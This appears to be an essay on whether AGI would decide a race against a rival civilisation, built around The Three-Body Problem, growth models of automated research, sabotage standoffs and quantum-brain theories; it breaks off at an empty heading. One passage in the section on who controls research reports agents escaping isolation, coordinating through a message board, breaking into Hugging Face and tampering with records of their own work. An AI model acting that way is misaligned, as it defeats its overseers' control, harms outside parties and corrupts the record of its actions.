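# Whether AGI decides a race against a rival civilisation, and whether physics, compute or research insight limits it

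## The thought experiment and the terms of the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the intellectual work of human experts in all fields, including scientific research. People who expect someone to build it disagree about how it would affect the balance of power. Some think the first side to have it would win any contest it entered. They also disagree about whether the builders are held back by undiscovered physics, physical limits on computers, a shortage of chips, or a shortage of ideas. A Chinese science fiction trilogy poses these questions in an unusually clean form, because its humanity has four centuries' warning of an invasion but can make no further progress in fundamental physics.

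### The novel

Liu Cixin published *The Three-Body Problem* in 2006, followed by its sequels *The Dark Forest* in 2008 and *Death's End* in 2010, according to Quillette's review *China, the West, and The Three-Body Problem* (2024). Ken Liu's English translation of the first volume came out in November 2014, according to GLLI's *Speculative Fiction in Translation* (2021).

The story begins in China's Cultural Revolution, when Ye Wenjie, the daughter of a persecuted physicist, secretly broadcasts a message into space, using the sun to amplify it. She wants someone to come and deal with humanity's moral failings. The Trisolarans, whose planet follows an unstable orbit around three stars four light years away, hear her and send a fleet to take Earth. The crossing will last about 400 years, at an average of one hundredth of the speed of light. Human technology advances so fast that the Trisolarans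 fear they will lose the battle when they arrive, so they send "sophons" ahead, which are protons they have unfolded and turned into programmable machines. Sophons send messages home faster than light and can watch everything on Earth except the inside of a human brain. They also scramble the results of particle-accelerator experiments, which stops human work on fundamental physics (the basic laws of nature, as opposed to engineering with known laws).

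Humanity first pours its resources into a space fleet, wrecking its economy and environment. Once people give up on the war and return to ordinary life, they recover, and their technology improves a great deal even though fundamental physics stays blocked. Their warships can reach 15% of the speed of light, compared with 10% for the Trisolaran fleet, and nearly everyone expects to win. Then a single Trisolaran probe arrives ahead of the fleet and destroys almost all the human ships by ramming them one after another. The probe's surface is held together by the strong nuclear force, which binds the particles in an atomic nucleus, and no human weapon can mark it. In Liu's telling, two centuries of better engineering cannot make up for one piece of physics that only the other side has.

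An astronomer named Luo Ji saves Earth for a while with a threat. He works out that the galaxy is full of hidden civilisations that destroy any world whose position becomes known, and he arranges to broadcast the position of Trisolaris if the invasion goes on. The Trisolarans back down, but they attack again when control of the broadcast passes to someone who they rightly guess will never send it. Older and stronger civilisations eventually destroy both worlds.

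### Mowshowitz's argument

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger now known for his regular coverage of AI, reviewed the trilogy in January 2019, before chatbots had made AGI a common subject. In the review, he asks what he would do if he were in charge of planning for the battle. He would wait until the last fifty years to build warships and until the last ten or less to move to a full war economy. He would devote the early centuries to research in every field, economic growth, raising human intelligence by genetic and other means, and sending people out of the solar system in case the defence failed. He would also do everything he could to build AGI, starting in the first year.

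He argues only briefly for that last item. The Trisolarans have had a long time to build AGI and apparently have not done it, which he takes as evidence that the problem is hard. But he thinks "the bottleneck is unlikely to be basic physics", so the sophons have probably not blocked AGI. He allows one exception, a pure shortage of computing power, and adds that even this would not look like a problem of basic physics. Because the Trisolarans feel the need to sabotage human science, he concludes that they cannot be very far ahead and that AGI therefore has a chance. He concedes in a parenthesis that the plan would presumably have failed, given what the later books reveal.

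That short passage contains four claims:

1. AGI would decide the race.
2. Missing physics does not block AGI.
3. A shortage of compute might.
4. The rival is within reach.

Mowshowitz never states the first of these outright. He says there is a chance, and he pursues several other plans at the same time. But there would be little reason to do everything possible to get AGI, and to put it ahead of weapons, unless having it could turn a losing position into a winning one. The strong form of the claim is worth testing because people who want their own country to race for AGI usually rely on it.

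He is surer about physics, partly because he thinks science does not advance through a single sequence of discoveries that an enemy can stop by blocking one of them. Liu may have deliberately ruled out AI as a way around the sophon block. At least one reader of the trilogy has pointed out that true AI in its world depends on quantum research, which the sophons would block. But that is a rule of the fiction, not evidence about real machines. Mowshowitz observes that writers who want to say something interesting about people mostly have to pretend that AI does not work. In the trilogy, human intelligence does not increase for centuries.

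His concession weakens his argument less than it seems to, for the same reason. He does not say which later revelation he has in mind. It could be the indestructible probe, or the ancient civilisations that can collapse a solar system into two dimensions. A third possibility is that the Trisolarans could also build AGI, and with better hardware, since they already know how to make a proton run a program. The first two are facts about Liu's universe, but the third applies to any race in which both sides can build the same thing, and it is a real difficulty for the idea that AGI decides a race in favour of whoever wants it most.

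The assumption that humanity could catch up with the Trisolarans is the weakest part of the thought experiment, even within the story. In *Liu Cixin's Three Body Trilogy*, Wang describes their technology as "significantly more advanced" than ours, and the battle with the probe supports this. Mowshowitz's only evidence against it is the sabotage.

The claims need separate tests because each can fail on its own, with different consequences. If AGI would not decide the race, it hardly matters what limits it. If AGI needs undiscovered physics, the sophons have already defeated the plan. If it needs more compute, a civilisation with four hundred years can surely build the factories and power stations. And if the rival is far enough ahead, humans could lose even if they are right about everything else. It makes sense to ask first how much AGI would matter to the race, then what limits it, and last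 how anyone could know where the rival stands.

Mowshowitz thinks the problem would still be hard even if physics were not the limit and chips were plentiful. The obvious remaining candidate is research insight, meaning new ideas about how to build and train AI systems, as opposed to more hardware to run them on. He does not discuss it, but any test of his claims about compute has to include it.

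### What a bottleneck is

Mowshowitz's argument leans heavily on the word "bottleneck", and people use it for several different things. Take a bakery with two ovens, each of which bakes 100 loaves an hour, and four bakers, each of whom can shape 75. The bakers could turn out 300 loaves but the ovens can only take 200, so the shop sells 200. In symbols:

loaves per hour = the smaller of (100 × ovens) and (75 × bakers)

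Hiring two more bakers only makes raw dough pile up, but buying a third oven raises output to 300. The ovens were the bottleneck, which is the input whose increase would speed things up most while the other inputs stay fixed. Economists also call this the binding constraint. To compare inputs fairly, one has to raise each by the same proportion, say 10%, because "one more oven" and "one more baker" are not comparable amounts.

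The bottleneck can change as soon as someone relieves it. With three ovens and four bakers, the shop is in balance, and adding only an oven or only a baker produces no more bread. Bottlenecks vary by shop and over time, so two rival bakeries on the same street can have different ones. The formula is also stricter than most real cases, where a clever baker can get a little more out of a crowded oven, so how far one input can replace another has to be measured.

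Three other things often go by the same name.

- **A requirement** is something the work cannot do without. Bread requires flour, but a bakery with a full storeroom gains nothing from another sack.
- **A hard ceiling** is a level that no amount of any input will pass. If the building has room for ten ovens and can never grow, the shop will never bake more than 1,000 loaves an hour. At 200 loaves that ceiling exists and has no effect on today's sales.
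- **A delay** is a wait that ends by itself. The new oven takes six months to arrive, and nobody has to discover anything in the meantime.

Physics can be a requirement, a ceiling, a delay or a bottleneck for AGI, so the claim that "AGI needs physics" is ambiguous. Chip designers need quantum mechanics to make transistors work, but they have had it for generations, so that requirement is already met. The laws of nature put a ceiling on how much a machine can compute with a given amount of energy, which matters only to someone working close to it. A chip factory takes years to build, a delay that would be trivial on Liu's timetable but could be fatal on a shorter one. Undiscovered physics would be the bottleneck only if finding more of it would speed up AGI more than a similar increase in chips or ideas.

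The sophons make the distinction matter more. Ordinarily, people who lack some piece of physics can look for it, but the sophons have spoiled the accelerators, so people can't use accelerators to find it. If AGI depended on what the accelerators would have shown, a requirement that people had not yet met would have become a limit on their progress. Mowshowitz is betting that AGI has no such requirement.

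### AGI, compute and lead

Breadth and the ability to do scientific research are the parts of the AGI definition given at the start that matter most in a contest like this one. A program that can only play chess or predict the shapes of proteins isn't AGI, however useful it is and even if it beats every human at its task. Humanity in the novel wants AGI because it needs weapons, materials and strategies that its own scientists can't produce in time, and a system that only answered questions from existing textbooks would be little help with that.

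The definition leaves out speed and cost. If the first AGI did the work of one good physicist and cost more to run than the physicist's salary, it would meet the definition but change almost nothing. A million copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would have a far larger effect. The value of AGI in a race therefore depends partly on how many copies its owner can run, so the first of the four claims cannot be fully separated from the supply of computing power.

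Compute means the calculations that AI developers can perform. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The total depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers use compute to train a system, to run the trained system, and to do the experiments that help them decide what to train next, so a shortage can limit any of these activities.

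A lead is the time that passes before the follower matches what the leader can do today. If one side builds something in 2030 and the other builds its equal in 2032, the lead in 2030 was two years. The length of a lead therefore depends on the follower's speed as much as on the leader's knowledge. When the Trisolarans spoil accelerators, they learn no new physics, but they lengthen their lead because the humans need longer to catch up. This also means Wang and Mowshowitz need not contradict each other, since a civilisation can have far better technology and still be only a few centuries ahead of a fast learner.

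To decide a race, AGI would have to give one civilisation a technological lead large enough to settle the conflict on that civilisation's terms before the rival can copy or counter it. Strategists call this a decisive advantage. Whether a lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do before it runs out. If a fleet sets out with a 200-year lead but takes 400 years to arrive, defenders who are free to advance can catch up before it gets there.

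The same questions arise between the United States and China because companies in both countries are competing to build the most capable AI systems. The American government restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers because it believes a lack of compute will hold them back. Both governments have years to prepare, rather than the centuries Liu's characters have. Neither can see everything the other country's laboratories are doing, so each has to guess how long the lead is and whether AGI would make it decisive.

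## Whether AGI would decide the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to the book, he meant technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. An AI project would gain one by getting far enough ahead of the next best project, and the faster AI improved around human level, the wider that gap would become.

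In Liu's novel, humanity only needs the invasion to fail, which takes less than world domination. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. The advantage also depends on the opponent, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The looser sense of the term introduced earlier, a lead that settles one conflict in time, fits both the novel and the contest between the United States and China.

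There are few clear historical examples. One of Grace's readers proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men twice defeated millions. Others replied that disease contributed much to the victories and that many local rebels joined the Spaniards. Spanish weapons might not have been decisive against a healthy and united enemy.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AGI decides a race may mean any of three things:

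- AGI is necessary, so a side without it will lose.
- AGI is sufficient, so the side that gets it first will win.
- AGI is the best use of the next unit of effort, so one more year of work or one more billion dollars helps most if it goes there.

AGI is not necessary in the novel. Luo Ji's threat holds off the Trisolarans for a while, and ordinary human science had already frightened them into sabotage. Outside fiction, the United States and China can each already devastate the other with nuclear weapons, so a side without AGI could still avoid defeat, at least until the other side's AGI found a defence against missiles.

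The argument that AGI is sufficient has four premises:

1. AGI automates research for the side that builds it.
2. Automated research speeds up the technologies that would settle the conflict.
3. The speed-up outruns the rival's copying and countermeasures.
4. All this happens before the deadline.

If any one of them fails, AGI could still make its owner rich without winning the race.

### Who controls the research

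Part of the first premise is true by definition, and the owner might be able to run many copies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match expert AI researchers and cost no more to run than today's systems. They estimate that the compute of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

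The words "for the side that builds it" are harder to defend. An AGI won't help its builders win if they can't control it, however good it is at physics. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposed to run in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. These systems fell short of AGI, and nothing in the episode resembled a bid for power. But OpenAI failed to keep them isolated, and a government that asked an AGI to design its weapons would need far more control than that. A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its builders didn't intend, could also corrupt the successors it helped to build.

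Control is itself a research problem, and people might solve it before they build AGI, but the closer the race, the less reason there is to expect this. Humanity in Mowshowitz's scenario could spend a century on the problem, while a country three months ahead of its rival could spend only three months on it before using up its lead.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the most detailed case for the second premise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

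Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the number of AI workers of a given ability that developers can run grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power each worker needs falls about tenfold and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total would grow at a rate much closer to that of AI effort than that of human effort.

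How much faster technology would then advance depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value. They use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)<sup>0.75</sup> ÷ (technology level)<sup>2.4</sup>

The 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and the 2.4 accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technological growth in the model settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty, which multiplies it by about another 29 over a decade. The total increase in effort is roughly 620-fold.

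MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in total. In the model, that produces more than 300 years of progress.

### Experiments and factories

One objection is that research also needs laboratories, and experiments take time no matter how fast anyone thinks. *Contra EY*, a forum post written against the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how AGI could destroy humanity, gives examples. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Scientists first synthesised messenger RNA for vaccines in 1984, but nobody mass-manufactured such a vaccine for another 36 years. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but it could draw on decades of earlier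 aircraft. *Contra EY* predicts that AGI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of human hands.

These delays include more than the time needed for the physical work. People spent some of the 36 years on wrong ideas and waiting for money, and AGI would presumably cut some of that time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to include the physical side of research in their model by treating research as 70% thinking and 30% physical labour and equipment, and holding the physical part fixed. Over ten years, their formula then requires about 7,400 times as much thinking instead of 620 times, and they allow for 10,000. A ten-million-fold increase in thinking is still far more than enough.

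But this assumes that more thinking can always make up for a laboratory that doesn't grow, with diminishing returns. In a footnote, they try a different model, in which researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for one experiment before starting the next. In that model, ten million times the effort raises technological growth to 19.6% a year. That is above the roughly 15% needed for tenfold progress, but it doesn't yet allow for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions. Nobody has any data on research at ten million times today's effort, so the choice between the two models, on which a lot depends, is a guess.

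They also argue that the slowest field does not hold back overall progress. If mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced quickly enough, the world could still get its century of progress even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all. That is a good argument about how much richer or more knowledgeable people would become, but it is weaker in a war. Humanity's fleet needed a weapon that could damage one probe, and a hundred years of mathematics might not have supplied it. This is especially true if the weapon required new physics, because high-energy particle physics is one of the fields they expect AI to speed up least.

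### What if the rival builds it too?

The simplest objection to the third premise, raised by a reader who replied to Mowshowitz, is that the Trisolarans could build AGI too, perhaps on better computers. The sophons could read an AGI's program, although they can't read human thoughts, so the Trisolarans could probably copy an AGI that humans built as soon as it worked.

Mowshowitz could answer that humanity only has to catch up. If there is a limit to technology and AGI takes both sides most of the way there, a head start of 1,000 years would matter much less than it does now. That would give humanity a chance, but it wouldn't support the claim that AGI favours whoever builds it first.

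Copying is slower on Earth, but it usually happens. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but barely changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, which left America's enemies with slightly worse planes, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI. His one exception is a hard takeoff, in which an AI rapidly improves itself past some threshold and leaves everyone else behind. He doubts that this will happen while compute is so often the limiting resource. Anyone who does expect it, he argues, should worry most about control, because the builders would have no time to fix one version before the next arrived.

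I think Alexander leaves out a case in between, because AI could speed up research a great deal without any overnight leap.

 

Suppose country A gets AGI six months before country B, and AGI makes research ten times as fast. By the time B has its own AGI, A has made five years' worth of ordinary progress. B now speeds up too, but needs six months to reach the point where A already is. The lead is still six months, but each month of it now equals ten months of ordinary progress. In Grace's summary, Bostrom similarly says that a project that starts its rapid improvement just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader finishes.

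Whether that lead is decisive depends on what A can do with it. A probably couldn't build much in six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse say new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, though Tesla's exceptionally fast factory in Shanghai took ten months. Even a finished chip factory takes 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into chips, according to a comment reproduced in *Contra EY*.

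Software needs no new factories, and Chan and colleagues say cyberspace is one area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. But they also expect that digital defences could improve as fast as attacks, which would help a rival whose AI is not too far behind.

The productivity jump a competitor needs also depends on its size. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. His argument is stronger against a lone company taking over the world than it is for the United States or China, since either could outproduce the other with a far smaller jump.

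### Being first and using it widely

Graylin rejects the idea that AGI would give a decisive advantage in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (Asia Society, 2026). He argues that the race has no finish line, because AI improves continuously and competitors can copy it. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, and notes that OpenAI soon offered the public a model about as good at cybersecurity as Anthropic's Mythos.

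The nuclear example only partly supports him. Four years were enough to end the war with Japan, but not to settle the contest with the Soviet Union. His evidence about today's models shows how fast companies copy each other while humans still direct most of the research, but not that the gap would stay harmless if one side's research sped up tenfold.

His argument about adoption is stronger. He writes that the American military can take more than twelve months to certify a new model, and planners reportedly used a 20-month-old model for recent operations against Iran. If the military uses models that old, a laboratory's three-month lead gives it little advantage.

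The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that new technologies shift power mainly through how widely an economy adopts them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, while American companies spend heavily on the race for AGI. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and Chinese firms are racing to mass-produce humanoid robots. But this strategy is partly a response to smaller budgets and American chip controls, so it is weak evidence that Chinese developers consider AGI unimportant.

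A supporter of racing could reply that AGI is unlike electricity, whose benefits depended on millions of people wiring their homes. A single company's data centres could run more AI researchers than a whole country employs. But factories would still have to build what those researchers designed, and Graylin reports that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. If both countries developed AGI within months of each other, the one that could build things faster might gain more from it, even if it developed AGI second. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise the possibility that authoritarian countries could grow their industry faster after AGI by saving and reinvesting more.

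### Sabotage and retaliation

A rival that believed AGI would be decisive would have a strong reason to act before anyone finished it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state threatens to sabotage, by cyberattack or other means, any AI project that could upset the balance of power. They think a carefully maintained standoff could discourage such projects without leading to war.

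If MAIM worked, the third premise would be false, because nobody would get far enough ahead to use an advantage. But MAIM may not be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain. A crisis over such a threat would be harder to manage if events moved faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and people would have had to handle it without thinking any faster.

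Sabotage also requires the rival to notice the project. Bostrom, as Grace summarises him, thinks governments might easily monitor very large projects but struggle to trace small ones that were secret from the beginning. The Trisolarans do not have this difficulty, and since they can disrupt every particle accelerator on Earth, they could presumably disrupt a data centre too if they understood its purpose.

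Even a finished AGI might not be safe to use as a weapon. Graylin argues that its owner would have to launch an untested, all-out strike before the advantage disappeared, and that the rival's response would devastate both sides. This argument is persuasive as long as the rival can still retaliate. A decisive advantage would include the ability to prevent retaliation, but the attacker would have to be very sure it had that ability.

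### The arithmetic of catching up

The fourth premise is about time, and here the novel is kinder to humanity. Liu gives no figure for how far ahead the Trisolarans are, so suppose it is 1,000 years of progress at their normal pace, with 400 years until the fleet arrives. If the Trisolarans stood still, humanity would have to cover 1,000 years of progress in 400, or 2.5 times their normal pace. If they kept advancing normally, they would add another 400 years, and humanity would have to cover 1,400 in the same time, or 3.5 times their pace. In general:

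pace needed = (head start ÷ years left) + rival's pace

If the Trisolarans copied AGI at the start and sped up tenfold, humanity would need to advance at 12.5 times the Trisolarans' normal pace.

A century of progress in a decade is a pace of 10, well above 3.5. Suppose humans matched the Trisolarans' normal pace until they had AGI and then moved ten times as fast, while the Trisolarans carried on as before. Humanity would gain nine years of progress on them every year and catch up about 111 years after AGI. AGI could arrive as late as year 289 and still be in time.

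In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, keeping up that pace for a century would require research effort to grow by 40% a year, multiplying it about 400 trillion times. Their argument covers only the first decade. Humanity would need less growth if it could study Trisolaran technology, since copying is easier than inventing, but the sophons let the Trisolarans study humans without letting humans study them.

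For the United States and China, the deadline is whatever crisis comes first, rather than a fixed date such as the arrival of a fleet. A six-month advantage therefore helps only if the crisis falls within those six months or the leading country starts one. Alexander allows that AI might tip the balance of "a badly timed war".

### Where the next unit of effort should go

AGI could still be the best thing to work on even if it didn't guarantee victory. There is a good case for this in the novel. Warships are useless against the probe, while AGI could help with nearly every other plan, including better weapons and escape from the solar system. Humanity also has little idea how long AGI would take to build or to control, which is a reason to begin early. The main argument against working on AGI is that the sophons would pass the results to the Trisolarans, who might learn how to build it if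 they had failed to do so themselves.

The calculation is different for the United States because so much money already goes into frontier AI. The four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion in AI spending for this year, according to Brookings. The calculation therefore depends on what the next billion would buy. On Graylin's figures, halving a twelve-month certification process would get new models to the armed forces six months sooner, twice the gain from a three-month lead in the laboratory.

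## Whether AGI needs physics that nobody knows yet

None of this helps a civilisation that cannot build AGI. If AGI depends on an undiscovered law of physics, humanity cannot build it while the sophons are in place.

The human brain is the best reason to think AGI doesn't need unknown physics. It does general reasoning, including reasoning about physics, on about 20 watts. If it works by laws that physicists already know, a machine could match it without any new ones. The argument depends on that assumption about the brain, and it doesn't explain how to build the machine.

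### How much computing a brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how fast a computer would have to be. By matching the brain he means doing its tasks, though not necessarily the way a brain does them. Examples include turning a description of a difficult software problem into working code within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week.

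Carlsmith's main method is to estimate the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. As a rough illustration, a brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. If each synapse carried three signals a second, and a computer needed ten operations to work out the effect of each signal, the total would be 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. The answer depends on the assumptions, and he finds anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible.

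He checks this range mainly by scaling up from artificial systems that already do part of the brain's work, such as processing images, and by using the brain's energy supply to put an upper limit on how much it could compute. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

A single chip of the kind in the earlier compute example performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. So most of Carlsmith's range needs only hardware that people already make. He warns that a real machine would also need enough memory, fast enough connections and the right software, which may be very hard to create. His estimate is not evidence against an unknown physical law at work in the brain, because he sets quantum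 effects aside from the start.

People can know the physics of a system without understanding how it works. Carlsmith points out that biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. When he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose physics is completely understood. They could observe and change anything in it, but the methods did not give them a meaningful account of how it processed information. Brains could be hard to understand for the same reason, even if they involve no unknown physics.

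### Why physicists think they know the relevant laws

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Sean Carroll (2021) examines what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. Physicists know that this theory is incomplete, but it is an effective field theory, which means it should hold within a specified range of energies and interaction strengths. Carroll argues that once experiments have confirmed such a theory within its range, physicists can expect it to stay accurate there whatever they discover elsewhere. They have now tested the Core Theory at the energies that matter in chemistry, biology and technology.

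An undiscovered particle that affected the brain would have to interact with the electrons or atomic nuclei in neurons. The same interaction would let physicists produce the particle by colliding ordinary ones, and they would probably have seen it by now. Any particle they have missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to have a noticeable effect on a neuron. Physicists ran these collision experiments before any sophon could have interfered with the accelerators.

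Carroll allows for loopholes, one of which is that quantum mechanics might need changing in the way Roger Penrose has proposed. Penrose also thinks the brain uses the changed physics, so his theory is the most serious challenge to the existence proof.

### Penrose, Hameroff and the quantum brain

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, which says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't consist in following rules, which is all a computer program does. The usual reply is that mathematicians can see this only if they already know the rules are consistent, and nobody can prove that their own reasoning is consistent.

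If human understanding isn't computation, something in the brain must do what no computer can. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states, such as being in two places. Penrose proposes that a superposition of different arrangements of mass collapses by itself, at a speed set by gravity:

collapse time ≈ ħ ÷ gravitational energy of the separation

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A larger separated mass collapses sooner. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, think this collapse happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. They call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

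An ordinary quantum computer also uses superpositions, but it wouldn't satisfy Penrose's theory, because a conventional computer can reproduce its results given enough time. The theory requires a collapse that no computer can reproduce, and physicists don't know the law that would govern it. If Penrose is right, and scientific work depends on the ability he attributes to this collapse, then no number of ordinary chips will produce AGI.

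Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long superpositions could survive in a warm, wet brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its outer membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have all those ions on both sides at once. One collision with another particle ends an ion's superposition, because the particle carries away information about where the ion was. This is decoherence. A single ion would last about 10<sup>-14</sup> seconds, and with a million of them the first collision comes a million times sooner:

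10<sup>-14</sup> seconds ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds

Neurons take about 10<sup>-3</sup> seconds to fire. Tegmark calculated that a superposition would last longer in a microtubule than in a neuron, but still only 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds, counting just the electrical force of the nearest ion. The signal he was considering would take about 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> seconds to travel along a short microtubule, which is five million times as long as its superposition would last.

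Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely and say that no current quantum theory of the mind relies on them. They disagree with Tegmark about microtubules. He modelled an electrical kink in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart along the tube. In Orch OR, each protein is in a superposition of two shapes, and its atomic nuclei move only about their own width, some seven orders of magnitude less. In Tegmark's formula, halving the distance doubles the superposition's survival time, so this change alone would raise his estimate from 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds to about 10<sup>-6</sup>. Further corrections to the electrical forces bring the result to between 10<sup>-5</sup> and 10<sup>-4</sup> seconds.

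That is still at least ten times too short, since Orch OR needs superpositions that last from milliseconds up to about a second. To reach 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> seconds, Hagan and his co-authors suggest that energy from the cell keeps the surrounding water ordered, and that a gel of the protein actin extends the protected region. Their argument that superpositions last long enough therefore depends mostly on the water and the gel.

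They also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what happens in experiments. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), reply that the formula is an approximation that fails at very low temperatures, which brains don't have. They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but disagree with Tegmark that this rules out every quantum account of the brain. Their own figures are weak evidence, because they give 10<sup>-10</sup> seconds in the text and 10<sup>-16</sup> in a table for what appears to be the same calculation.

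All three papers rest on calculations, and better calculations could presumably change the microtubule figure again. But Penrose's argument needs more than a long-lived superposition. The brain would also have to use the superposition for thinking, its collapse would have to do something no computer can do, and research would have to depend on that. The last condition is the most doubtful, because much of this debate concerns consciousness, whereas AGI as defined here only has to do the work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on ordinary digital chips. Penrose could reply that original science is different, but he would then have to say which part of it no program will ever do.

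Liu's novel comes close to taking Penrose's side. One of Mowshowitz's readers remarked that true AI depends on quantum research in the novel's world. If so, the existence proof fails there and the sophons have blocked AGI. But if Liu means research on quantum computers, engineers can build those from laws they already know and would learn nothing useful from a particle accelerator. The sophons would then have to sabotage the computers directly, which might be easy, since one stray particle can ruin a superposition.

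### Cutting one link

Mowshowitz thinks that in the trilogy, scientific discovery works as it does in the computer game *Civilization*, where a player accumulates research points to unlock discoveries one after another. He argues that real scientists would tinker, try other experiments and find a way round.

The history of computing mostly supports him, but some links to physics did matter. The transistor, for example, depended on the quantum theory of how electrons move through crystals.

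| Device | Physics it uses | When physicists had it | When the device appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Stimulated emission of light | 1917 | 1960 |
| Transistor | Behaviour of electrons in crystals | 1928–1931 | 1947 |
| Flash memory | Electrons tunnelling through a thin barrier | 1928 | 1984 |
| Hard-disk head using giant magnetoresistance | Large changes in electrical resistance in layered magnetic metals | 1988 | 1997 |

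The discovery behind the disk head concerned what known laws do in thin layers of metal, and physicists made it in a materials laboratory. The disk head is still the best case for new physics, because the discovery was less than ten years old when engineers used it. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Developing this method took decades of engineering but didn't require a new law of nature.

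Accelerators have contributed far less to computing. Since the early 1970s physicists have used them to discover the charm quark, the W and Z particles, the top quark and the Higgs boson, and no chip design depends on any of these. Carroll says the last fundamental discovery used in technology was arguably the pion, in 1947. Chip makers use small accelerators to drive impurities into silicon, but they need only the beam, not anything physicists have discovered with accelerators. The World Wide Web began at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but only as a way for physicists to share information.

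If an enemy had struck much earlier and stopped all research on atoms in 1900, people could still have built computers from mechanical relays or vacuum tubes, as they did in the 1940s. So Mowshowitz is right that there would have been another route. But ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, performed about 5,000 additions a second, and it would take 200 billion ENIACs to match one chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Blocking one area of research can therefore make a technology impractical even if it remains possible in principle. The sophons arrived decades too late to do this to computing.

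### Learning physics from very little data

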